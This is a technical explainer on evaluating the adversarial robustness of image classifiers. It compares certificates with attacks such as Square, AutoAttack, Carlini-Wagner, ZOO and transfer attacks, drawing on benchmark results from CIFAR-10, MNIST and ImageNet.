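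Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, and together they leave 40%, because B breaks two of the six images that survive A. The two 60% figures alone don't determine the combined accuracy. It would still be 60% if both attacks had broken the same four images, and 20% if they had broken no image in common. The true robust accuracy could be lower than 40%, since a third attack might break images 7 to 10.

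Surviving attack A doesn't prove that an image would survive attack B, even if A is stronger overall. Suppose that, of ten images, A breaks images 1 to 9 and B breaks only image 10. A is far stronger by the usual measure, but B breaks the only image that survives A.

Surviving attack A proves robustness to attack B only if A breaks every image that B breaks. AutoAttack is certain to break every image broken by the Square run it contains. A longer Square run is also certain to break every image that a shorter one breaks if both use the same random numbers and the same schedule for shrinking the squares. A run with a different random seed may miss some of those images, even though the algorithm is the same.

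The inference would also be valid if A tried every permitted image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, so there are up to about 10^3780 permitted images. No attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A certificate covers them all without trying each one, and it doesn't require running A.

### A model with a nearly complete answer

Zhang and colleagues trained one of the MNIST models in Croce and Hein's tests so that they could certify its robustness. An attack may change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white (l-infinity norm, ε = 0.3). MNIST has 10,000 test images, so one percentage point is 100 images.

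| | Accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.38% | 9,838 |
| After Square alone | 93.97% | 9,397 |
| After all of AutoAttack | 93.96% | 9,396 |
| Certified | 93.32% | 9,332 |

(The best network in Zhang and colleagues' own paper is a slightly different one, with 92.98% certified and 93.95% left after 200 steps of PGD.)

Square broke 441 images, and the three gradient attacks together broke only one that Square had missed. For this model and these attacks, surviving Square almost guaranteed surviving the others, but nobody could have known this before running them.

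The certificate guarantees that the 9,332 certified images stay correctly classified under any attack within the threat model, including attacks that nobody ran, whether they use gradients, scores, labels or a surrogate model. AutoAttack failed to break another 64 images that the proof doesn't cover, so other attacks within the threat model can take accuracy at most 0.64 points below AutoAttack's figure. A larger ε or a different norm would need a new certificate.

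Square's result gives only the upper bound on robust accuracy. Without the certificate, a model that scores 93.97% after Square could still have a true robust accuracy of zero.

### Why should a white-box search do at least as well?

Whether an image has an adversarial example within distance ε depends on the model and the threat model, not on what the attacker can see. An ideal attack would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, so an ideal white-box attack would break every image that any black-box attack breaks.

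The same conclusion holds even when search is limited. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack with the same number of evaluations and then put any remaining effort into gradients, so the best white-box strategy is never worse than the best black-box one.

Robustness to the best possible white-box attack would imply robustness to black-box attacks, but robustness to every practical black-box attack would not imply robustness to white-box ones. A model may have adversarial examples that an attacker with the weights finds easily, but that an attacker with 100 queries and no access to the model's scores almost never finds.

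Surviving a white-box attack like PGD doesn't prove that a model would survive Square, because existing white-box attacks aren't the best possible ones. PGD can stop at an image that the model still classifies correctly while an adversarial example exists elsewhere, and it doesn't switch to Square when it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues note that, because the problem is non-convex, PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause. On the certified MNIST model, the strongest gradient attack left 94.88% accuracy, and Square broke 91 more images despite having less information.

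### How far do certificates reach today?

On harder images, the bounds can still be close together, but getting them close lowers the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' best certified CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 33.06% and an accuracy of 34.58% after PGD, a gap of 1.52 points, but it classifies just 45.98% of unaltered images correctly. Madry's adversarially trained model has no useful lower bound, but its accuracy after AutoAttack is 44.04%, almost as high as the certified network's accuracy with no attack.

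Newer work has improved on these results, but much of the research on l-infinity certificates still uses small images or small changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares recent methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TinyImageNet at 1/255 and a downscaled version of ImageNet. It leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a different family of methods, based on Lipschitz constants, does best. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a standard seven-layer network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels.

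One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Complete verification, the most precise approach, can in principle determine whether a model is robust on each image, but it may take very long. To run it on datasets larger than MNIST, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine.

Lipschitz methods make the proof take very little computation. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output can't change by more than K times the change in its input. If the correct class leads by m, and that lead has Lipschitz constant K, then no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the classification. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that computing this certified distance takes only one ordinary run of the model, and that the hard part is making the distance large enough to be useful.

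The difficulty is that the bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each of 32 layers has a bound of 1.2, the network's bound is about 342. A lead of 0.5 then certifies a distance of only about 0.0015, compared with 0.5 if every layer's bound were 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds its network largely from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. It avoids the attention layers used in transformers, whose Lipschitz constants are hard to control.

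This design let them train networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet and certify the networks' robustness under the l2 norm. The best results come from two networks, each trained for a different distance.

| l2 distance | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz result in the paper's comparison at distance 1 was 14.2%, so this is a large improvement. But with the certificates alone, accuracy under an attack within the smaller distance could be anywhere from 41.2% to 57.0%, a range of 15.8 points, compared with 0.64 points on MNIST. Running a strong attack on the same network could lower the upper end of that range.

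Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are the leading methods for l2 certification, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Its guarantee applies to this averaged classifier and is probabilistic, whereas Hu and colleagues obtain a deterministic one.

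An l2 certificate also gives a guarantee under the l-infinity norm, but a weak one for large images. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an l2 certificate of radius 1 covers l-infinity changes of up to about 0.66/255, because changing all 150,528 values by that amount produces an l2 distance of 1. RobustBench's usual l-infinity limit for ImageNet is 4/255, about six times as large.

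## Is Carlini-Wagner a black-box attack, and does a Square result cover it?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a white-box attack, although it often appears in lists of black-box attacks. At every step it computes a gradient through the network, which requires the network's weights. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes an attacker with complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters.

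The best possible white-box attack would break every image that Square breaks, but the Carlini-Wagner attack may be weaker than that. Measurements on the same models show how the two compare.

### How the attack works

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign an image x to a chosen wrong class t. Whether the model answers t is a yes-or-no matter, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The attack therefore uses a penalty f that shrinks as the image gets closer to class t, and minimizes

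‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f = max(highest score among the other classes − z(t), 0).

Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of δ, c is a positive constant and z(t) is the raw score of the target class. If a classifier gives four classes scores of 10, 8, 4 and 2, and the target is the second class, f is 10 − 8 = 2. f reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes.

The constant c sets how heavily the penalty f is weighted relative to the size of the change. Suppose a change of size d in the best direction lowers f from 1 to 1 − 2d, so that f reaches zero at d = 0.5. Up to that point the attack minimizes d² + c(1 − 2d), which is smallest at d = c. With c = 0.1, the attack makes a change of 0.1, and the model still classifies the image correctly. With c = 0.5, the change reaches 0.5 and the attack succeeds. On a real network, if c is much too large, the first steps mostly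 reduce the penalty, and the final change is larger than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search. Each round runs 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, although 1,000 steps usually give nearly the same result.

The altered image must also have valid pixel values, between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after every step can work poorly with an optimizer like Adam, which carries information over from earlier steps. The attack instead writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, a w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives about 0.98.

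The penalty f has stayed in use longer than the rest of the attack. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on MNIST. With a randomly chosen target, cross-entropy led to adversarial examples at an average l2 distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin between raw scores. They attribute the difference to the slope of the loss. Cross-entropy had a slope of about one millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial example, so no single c suited the whole search. Raw scores change almost linearly between those two points.

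The margin also explains why the attack defeats defensive distillation. Distillation made the raw scores nearly 100 times larger, so the cross-entropy gradient usually rounded to zero, as it does for the rescaled classifier described earlier. The gradient of the raw scores doesn't vanish this way, and the attack succeeded on every image.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also has an l-infinity version. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so plain gradient descent tends to shrink one change while another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes are below it.

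### Comparing a smallest change with a fixed limit

Square and APGD look for any adversarial example within a distance ε of the original input. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls such attacks fixed-budget attacks. Carlini-Wagner and FAB look for the smallest successful change, which makes them minimum-norm attacks in the paper's terms.

You can compare the two kinds of attack by counting an image as broken if the minimum-norm attack found a change of size at most ε. Suppose the attack finds l2 changes of 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.90 for five images. At ε = 0.5 it breaks three of them, which leaves 40% robust accuracy. At ε = 0.25 it breaks one, which leaves 80%. An average distance can't replace this count, because the average here is 0.47, below 0.5, even though two of the images survive at ε = 0.5.

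Robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as a failure, so a targeted attack has to try every wrong class and keep the smallest change. The result is still only an upper bound on robustness.

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the robust accuracy at every ε, whereas Square needs a new run for each ε. Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε for both kinds of attack, because a success rate at one limit says little about other limits. (They define the success rate as a share of all images in the dataset.)

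Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful however large the change to the image is, so their 100% success rates don't mean zero robust accuracy at a given ε. Their attack succeeded on every image for both the ordinary and the distilled CIFAR-10 network, but the average l2 change to the nearest wrong class was 0.17 on the ordinary network and 0.36 on the distilled one. A test at ε = 0.25 would probably show a clear difference between these networks, even though their success rates are the same.

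The amount of computation also has to match. The search over c multiplies the computation the attack needs, and Cinà and colleagues object to comparisons that don't count the computation some attacks use to tune their settings. Their benchmark, AttackBench, gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes through the network.

### Why it passes for a black-box attack

Much of the confusion about whether Carlini-Wagner is a black-box attack comes from its margin loss, which black-box attacks have borrowed. Square, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, minimizes the untargeted form of this loss. Unlike Square, the Carlini-Wagner attack follows the gradient and penalizes the size of the change. In a results table, "CW" may mean the original attack or just PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

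Attackers can also run the Carlini-Wagner attack on a surrogate model and try the resulting examples on the target model. Carlini and Wagner mention this possibility to justify assuming full access. Their penalty includes a setting, κ, that makes the attack continue until the target class outscores every other class by a chosen margin. These high-confidence examples transfer better to other models. The attack still needs the surrogate's weights, so the procedure is black-box only because of the transfer.

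A third source of confusion is *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which is a black-box version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It is named after zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its gradient. *ZOO* replaces the two things that the original attack takes from inside the network, the raw scores and the gradient.

ZOO uses the logarithms of the class probabilities in place of raw scores. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the difference between any two classes. Softmax divides every class's exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels when you subtract one logarithm from the other. In the four-class example, the first two classes have raw scores of 10 and 8 and probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The raw scores differ by 2, and so do the natural logarithms of the probabilities.

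### How many queries does the gradient take?

ZOO estimates the slope of the loss for one pixel value at a time. It raises the value by a small amount h, queries the model, lowers the value by h from its original level, and queries again. The estimate is

slope ≈ (f(x + h·e) − f(x − h·e)) / 2h,

where e is a vector that has a 1 at the chosen value and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues use h = 0.0001. If the two losses are 0.60002 and 0.59998, the slope is 0.00004/0.0002, or 0.2.

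Estimating the slope for each input value takes two queries. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries, more than the 5,000 that Square can use for its entire search in AutoAttack. For Inception-v3, whose images have 268,203 values, a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attacker with the weights can compute the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

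Chen and colleagues avoid computing full gradients. At each step, ZOO picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, and updates only those values. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 1,000 steps for each c and up to nine values of c, so attacking one image takes up to 2.3 million queries. A run stops early if the loss no longer falls.

Another practical problem is that h can be too small. On a scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A service that accepts only such images would round the change away, so both queries would return the same scores. The attacker would need a larger h and would get a cruder estimate.

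When the attacker can make enough queries, ZOO performs close to the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues compared the two on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a surrogate with the same architecture. They used 200 images for the untargeted attacks and made 900 targeted attempts. The success rate is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with no limit on how much the attack could change the image.

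| Attack | Untargeted: success, average l2 change | Targeted: success, average l2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, with the weights | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.38 |
| ZOO, with queries | 100%, 0.20 | 96.8%, 0.40 |
| Carlini-Wagner, from a surrogate | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 |

The surrogate attack does far worse, even though its changes are on average more than ten times larger. Few of its successes would count under the usual size limit of 0.5. The attacker trained the surrogate from only 150 images, so a better surrogate might have done better.

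On Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images with an average l2 change of 1.20, using up to 384,000 queries per image. Square's l2 version broke 92.9% of images on the same type of network with at most 10,000 queries, but with l2 changes of size 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that black-box attacks that seek the smallest change need significantly more queries than those with a fixed limit on the change.

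Robustness to Square therefore doesn't settle robustness to ZOO. ZOO makes little progress in a few thousand queries, so Square is the more serious threat at that scale. With millions of queries, ZOO approximates the original Carlini-Wagner attack and, on a model with useful gradients, may succeed on images where Square fails. Masked gradients interfere with both ZOO and the original attack, so on a model that has them, Square may be stronger regardless of the number of queries.

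### What AutoAttack contains instead

AutoAttack doesn't include the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it has close relatives of both of its parts. FAB looks for the smallest change, and the DLR loss starts from the same margin. In its untargeted form, with y as the correct class and s₁ and s₃ as the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

DLR = −(z(y) − highest other score) / (s₁ − s₃).

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the Carlini-Wagner loss as Croce and Hein define it. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores cancels any rescaling of the scores, as in the targeted version, and also changes which images the attack is steered toward. If the correct class scores 10 and the others score 8, 4 and 2, the Carlini-Wagner loss is −2 and DLR is −1/3. Raising the third score from 4 to 7 leaves the Carlini-Wagner loss at −2 but lowers DLR to −2/3. Since the attack maximizes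 the loss, DLR steers it toward images on which one wrong class scores well above the other wrong classes.

Croce and Hein ran APGD with each of three losses on 43 deterministic models, all under l-infinity threat models, with 100 iterations and five restarts. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the best run with the Carlini-Wagner loss, including runs of ordinary PGD, left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than the best run with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

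The 21-point gap occurred on a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, where the best attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss left 56.71% accuracy and the best with DLR left 35.15%. DLR was weaker on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, leaving about 44% accuracy compared with about 40% for the Carlini-Wagner loss. Croce and Hein chose DLR because its failures are less severe. Under l2 threat models, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

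### Does surviving Square cover it?

These runs also allow a direct comparison between Square and APGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, using the same models, test images and ε. The table shows the percentage of test images that eight of the CIFAR-10 models classified correctly under each attack at ε = 8/255.

| Model | No attack | Carlini-Wagner loss | Square alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
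| Carmon | 89.69 | 60.5 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Alayrac | 86.46 | 61.1 | 66.37 | 56.03 |
| Qin | 86.28 | 55.0 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 64.4 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 63.8 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Mustafa | 89.16 | 4.7 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 1.2 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Pang (2020) | 93.52 | 0.1 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The first three rows come from the top of Croce and Hein's list, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For the first ten models on that list, accuracy under Square is 7.07 to 10.34 points higher than under the full suite, and 5 to a little over 8 points higher than under an attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss alone. Each model therefore classifies at least 500 of the 10,000 test images correctly under Square but not under the attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss. The gap is fairly steady across the ten, so for models of this kind you could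 estimate one accuracy from the other to within a few points.

That guess is badly wrong for the last three rows. The model by Chan and colleagues keeps 71.43% accuracy under Square, more than any of the first ten, but a gradient attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss reduces it to about 1%. The 2020 model by Pang and colleagues, which is not the ensemble described earlier, drops from 35.82% under Square to almost nothing. The Square result for Pang's model is at least a sign of masked gradients, because it is far below the 89.48% left by APGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy already breaks Chan's model, so only someone who relied on Square alone would be misled.

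The table also includes the two models mentioned earlier, by Carmon and by Zhang and Xu, which have similar accuracy under Square but are 23 points apart under AutoAttack. Adding the Carlini-Wagner loss would not have exposed this gap, since Zhang and Xu's model scores about 4 points higher under it. Two attacks can give similar results for a model and both greatly overestimate its robustness, even when one uses gradients and the other doesn't.

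Of the 31 CIFAR-10 models with l-infinity threat models, 30 had lower robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss than under Square. The exception is the discontinuous model by Xiao and colleagues, with 20.44% under Square and about 32% under the Carlini-Wagner loss. On MNIST, Square was the strongest attack in the suite on most models and gave lower robust accuracy than the Carlini-Wagner loss on eight of nine. A good result against Square is therefore stronger evidence of robustness to Carlini-Wagner on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

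The original Carlini-Wagner attack is best known in its l2 form, where Square is weaker. On an l2-trained CIFAR-10 model by Augustin and colleagues, at ε = 0.5, Square leaves 83.10% accuracy and AutoAttack leaves 72.91%. APGD with cross-entropy alone leaves 74.70%. Since the choice of loss hardly matters here, an attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss would probably leave about the same accuracy as APGD, some 8 points below Square. On an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues, at ε = 3, Square leaves 46.6% and AutoAttack leaves 28.3%.

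### Does surviving the whole suite cover it?

Robustness to the full AutoAttack suite is much better evidence of robustness to the Carlini-Wagner loss than a Square result alone. On 41 of the 43 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and on one both reached zero. On the remaining model, Atzmon's, accuracy was about 40.0% under APGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 40.22% under AutoAttack, so the model classified at least a dozen test images correctly under all four AutoAttack attacks but misclassified them under this fifth one. Withstanding the suite on an image therefore doesn't guarantee withstanding this loss, although the difference in accuracy here is about 0.2 percentage points.

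These results are for the loss at a fixed ε. The original attack searches for much longer, taking up to 200,000 gradient steps per target class at Carlini and Wagner's settings, compared with 1,900 iterations for AutoAttack's three gradient attacks combined. A search that long might succeed on some images where AutoAttack fails. However, the original attack also tries to make the change smaller, which doesn't help once the change is within ε, and most of its runs had nearly converged after 1,000 steps.

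AttackBench gives some independent support for APGD, AutoAttack's main component. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and scored each attack by how close its curve of accuracy against ε came to the best result from all the attacks combined. APGD was one of four methods that consistently outperformed the rest. Another was DDN, an l2 minimum-norm attack, so searching for the smallest change does not in itself make an attack weaker.

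In the same benchmark, APGD scored 90.9% of the best possible value on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of implementation details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A difference that large could easily reverse a comparison between AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner. If a model appears to withstand only one of them, the implementations need checking before anyone draws a conclusion about the model.

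## Does Square predict other black-box attacks on adversarially trained models?

Robustness to Square is most likely to imply robustness to other black-box attacks when a model is adversarially trained. If training has gone well, the model is robust because it has fewer adversarial examples, which should hinder every attack. Some researchers already rely on this inference. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its AutoAttack results, because the suite includes Square, and treats those results as a sign of overall robustness. Measurements on ImageNet mostly support the inference when the other attacks use ordinary surrogates, but some of those attacks become more effective than Square when they use robust surrogates.

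### Why adversarial training should help against every attack

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimize over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the image, y its correct class and δ the change. The maximum doesn't depend on how an attacker searches for δ. If L is cross-entropy and the maximum is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model gives the correct class a probability above one half on every permitted version of the image, so no attack within the threat model can succeed on that image.

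Nobody can compute this maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.4 but the true maximum is 1.5, the image looks safe during training and may still have an adversarial example. Training can also lower the loss that PGD finds by making the model's gradients less useful. Robustness on training images also may not carry over to new ones. Adversarial training is therefore a good reason to expect protection against untested attacks, but it doesn't prove that the model has it.

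### How transfer and hybrid attacks work

Most of the transfer attacks in this section take repeated gradient steps on the surrogate, each changing every pixel value by a fixed amount α. The attack may exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

MI-FGSM reduces this risk by adding momentum. It keeps a running total g of past gradients:

g ← μg + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g).

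Suppose μ is 1 and one pixel's normalized gradient is 3, −1 and 2 millionths over three steps. The running total is then 3, 2 and 4 millionths, so the pixel value rises at each step. Without momentum, it would have fallen at the second step.

Other methods vary the image or the surrogate so that the attack can't depend on a single version of either. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, and Admix blends in parts of other images. Ghost Networks randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers. LGV trains the surrogate a little longer at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions.

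Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries to the target. BASES gives each surrogate a weight and computes an image that fools the weighted set. It then queries the target and uses the scores to adjust the weights. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches over ten weights instead of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. TREMBA first uses the surrogates to train a network that turns short codes into perturbations. It then searches over the codes with NES, the gradient-estimating attack described earlier, using the target's scores.

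The choice of surrogate limits both kinds of attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used each of 12 undefended ImageNet models as both surrogate and target, giving 144 pairs. No model could resist examples computed on itself. On other models, success depended on how well the surrogate matched the target, which architecture did not reliably predict. Examples transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, even though ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer.

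Robustness to a transfer attack thus depends on the surrogate as well as the target. Square uses no surrogate, so one Square result can't predict the success of a transfer attack for every surrogate an attacker might choose.

### Square against 13 other attacks

The best evidence for inferring robustness to other black-box attacks from robustness to Square comes from *RobustBlack*. The first version, posted in December 2024, didn't include Square, and none of its attacks succeeded on more than 4% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The revised version adds Square and SignFlip, a decision-based attack. It covers up to 14 black-box attacks and nine robust models from RobustBench, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an l-infinity limit of 4/255.

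The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. The surrogates were all ordinary models. The success rates appear to be shares of the images that a model originally classified correctly. (For a robust ResNet-18, the study lists 25.32% robust accuracy and a 50.53% success rate for AutoAttack. If the second figure were a share of all images, the two would imply about 76% accuracy without an attack, more than even an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 achieves.)

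| Attack | What it uses | Success, ordinary model | Success, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores, 1,000 queries | 79.04% | 16.05% |
| SignFlip | Labels, 1,000 queries | 40% or less | 4.29% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and scores, about 4,000 queries | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| BASES | Surrogates and scores, about 20 queries | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| Admix | One surrogate | 77.90% | 2.54% |
| LGV | One surrogate | 90.11% | 1.33% |

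The remaining transfer attacks also stayed below 3% on the robust model. Three attacks in the table did better than Square on the ordinary model, but on the robust model Square succeeded almost four times as often as the next best attack. An evaluator who chose a black-box attack by its results on undefended models would therefore have missed the most successful one against the robust model.

Square's success rate against the undefended model is somewhat uncertain. *RobustBlack* gives 79.04% as the starting point from which Square's success falls to about 16%, but it also reports 79% for Square at ε = 16/255 with twice as many queries, apparently against the robust model. Both figures could be correct, although another passage says TREMBA is the only attack to exceed 30% at very large perturbation budgets. The 79.04% is plausible for an undefended model. At ε = 4/255, Andriushchenko and colleagues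 needed 652 queries on average to fool an undefended ResNet-50, so a limit of 1,000 would cut off a fair number of searches. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 16.05% for the robust model.

Square broke more images than SignFlip or TREMBA, which limits how often either could succeed where Square failed. Square left 83.95% of the correctly classified images unbroken. SignFlip broke 4.29% of the correctly classified images, so even if all of those had survived Square, SignFlip broke at most 5.1% of the images that survived Square. For TREMBA, the limit is 4.2%. A randomly chosen image that survived Square would therefore very probably have survived SignFlip or TREMBA too.

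However, this is stronger evidence that the other attacks are weak than that Square predicts their success. SignFlip succeeded on only 4.29% of images, so an image picked at random would probably have survived it. The success rates don't show whether the attacks broke the same images, so we can't use them to determine whether images that survived Square were more likely to survive the other attacks. AutoAttack, which can use gradients, succeeded on 43.84% of images against the same model, so the black-box attacks missed many adversarial examples.

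Square also ran for only 1,000 queries, a fifth of its budget in AutoAttack. On the robust CIFAR-10 model that Yatsura and colleagues tested, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries with AutoAttack's schedule lowered accuracy by about ten points, so a full run would probably have widened Square's lead. TREMBA gained much less from a longer search, rising from 3.56% to 5.24% with four times its usual number of steps, or about 16,000 queries.

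### Does the pattern hold across models?

*RobustBlack* reports Square's results for seven of the nine robust models. Salman and colleagues trained the first three in the table with standard adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained the other four, which are much larger, and added extensive pretraining, data augmentation and weight averaging. The table gives success rates in per cent, again with ordinary surrogates.

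| Target | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 4.06 | 2.36 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 3.56 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 | 3.22 | 2.35 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
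| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 0.49 |

All 14 black-box attacks succeeded more often on each of Salman's models than on any of Liu's. The statistical form of the inference therefore holds here, because you could have predicted from the Square results alone which group would be more robust to each of the other attacks.

Within each group, Square's success rate predicts that of other attacks much less well. From ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50-2, Square's success rate falls from 20.58% to 15.09%, but MI-FGSM's barely changes and DI-FGSM's rises from 1.41% to 1.99%. Liu's four models differ by only 0.34 points under Square, less than the sampling error of a single figure, so their order means little. The seven models also come from just two training recipes, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it would be with seven unrelated models.

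*RobustBlack* attributes Square's decline on Liu's models partly to decision boundaries that differ from the surrogate's, but Square doesn't use a surrogate, so this can't explain its decline. A simpler explanation is that these models have fewer adversarial examples within ε, or ones that are harder to find by changing square regions of the image.

The low success rates also depend on the perturbation limit of 4/255. Against the robust ResNet-50, TREMBA's success rate rises from 3.56% at 4/255 to 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. At the same limits, BASES's rate rises from 2.83% to 5.09% and 13.76%. Doubling the number of queries at the largest limit raised TREMBA's rate by another five percentage points, although the study calls the effect of extra queries there negligible. A Square result at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence about robustness to attackers who may make larger changes.

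### What a robust surrogate changes

So far, all the surrogates have been ordinary models, while the targets were adversarially trained. An attacker can do better by downloading a robust model and using that as the surrogate. *RobustBlack* also tested this, replacing the ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate in the transfer attacks with an adversarially trained one. For the hybrid attacks, the robust surrogates included Swin-B, one of Liu's models.

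| Target | Square | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.56% | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

On Swin-L, BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55% and surpassed Square. Even MI-FGSM, a simple method that makes no queries during its search, did about as well as Square on the two larger models. On ResNet-18, Square stayed well ahead. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on both the target and the surrogate. The surrogates that would work against a model can't be inferred from its result under Square.

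The figures of 12.55% and 8.65% are comparable in that the target, evaluation protocol and ε are the same, but the attackers were not equally equipped. BASES had a surrogate that Liu and colleagues had trained with the same recipe as the target, while Square had no surrogate but could make about 50 times as many queries. Square might well have caught up if it had been given the 5,000 queries it gets in AutoAttack. The MI-FGSM result is more informative in one respect, because its robust surrogate came from a different research group, so the attack didn't need a surrogate closely related to the target.

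The gap between BASES and Square also shows that robustness to this Square run does not imply robustness to other black-box attacks. BASES's success rate on the correctly classified images was 3.9 percentage points higher, so at least 3.9% of those images survived Square but not BASES. That is more than a hundred images, since Swin-L classifies 59.56% of the 5,000 images correctly even under AutoAttack. The number is higher if Square broke any images that BASES did not.

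An attacker could use both methods, submitting the MI-FGSM image first and running Square only if it fails. Against Swin-L, this would succeed on at least 8.94% of images, and on 17.59% if the two attacks broke entirely different images.

Robust surrogates may help so much because their gradients resemble those of robust targets. On 1,000 ImageNet images, *RobustBlack* found that robust models' gradients were closer in direction to each other than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures. Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy. They think this is because the models rely on the same frequencies, meaning finer or coarser detail in the image.

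Results from LGV suggest that the gain from a robust surrogate comes from its robustness, not its architecture. Using a robust surrogate raised LGV's success rate against Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%, while it raised that of Ghost Networks from 0.53% to 8.16%. Both attacks started with the same robust model, but LGV's extra training destroyed the model's robustness. All ten versions collected from LGV for the test had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten versions from Ghost Networks averaged 51.54%.

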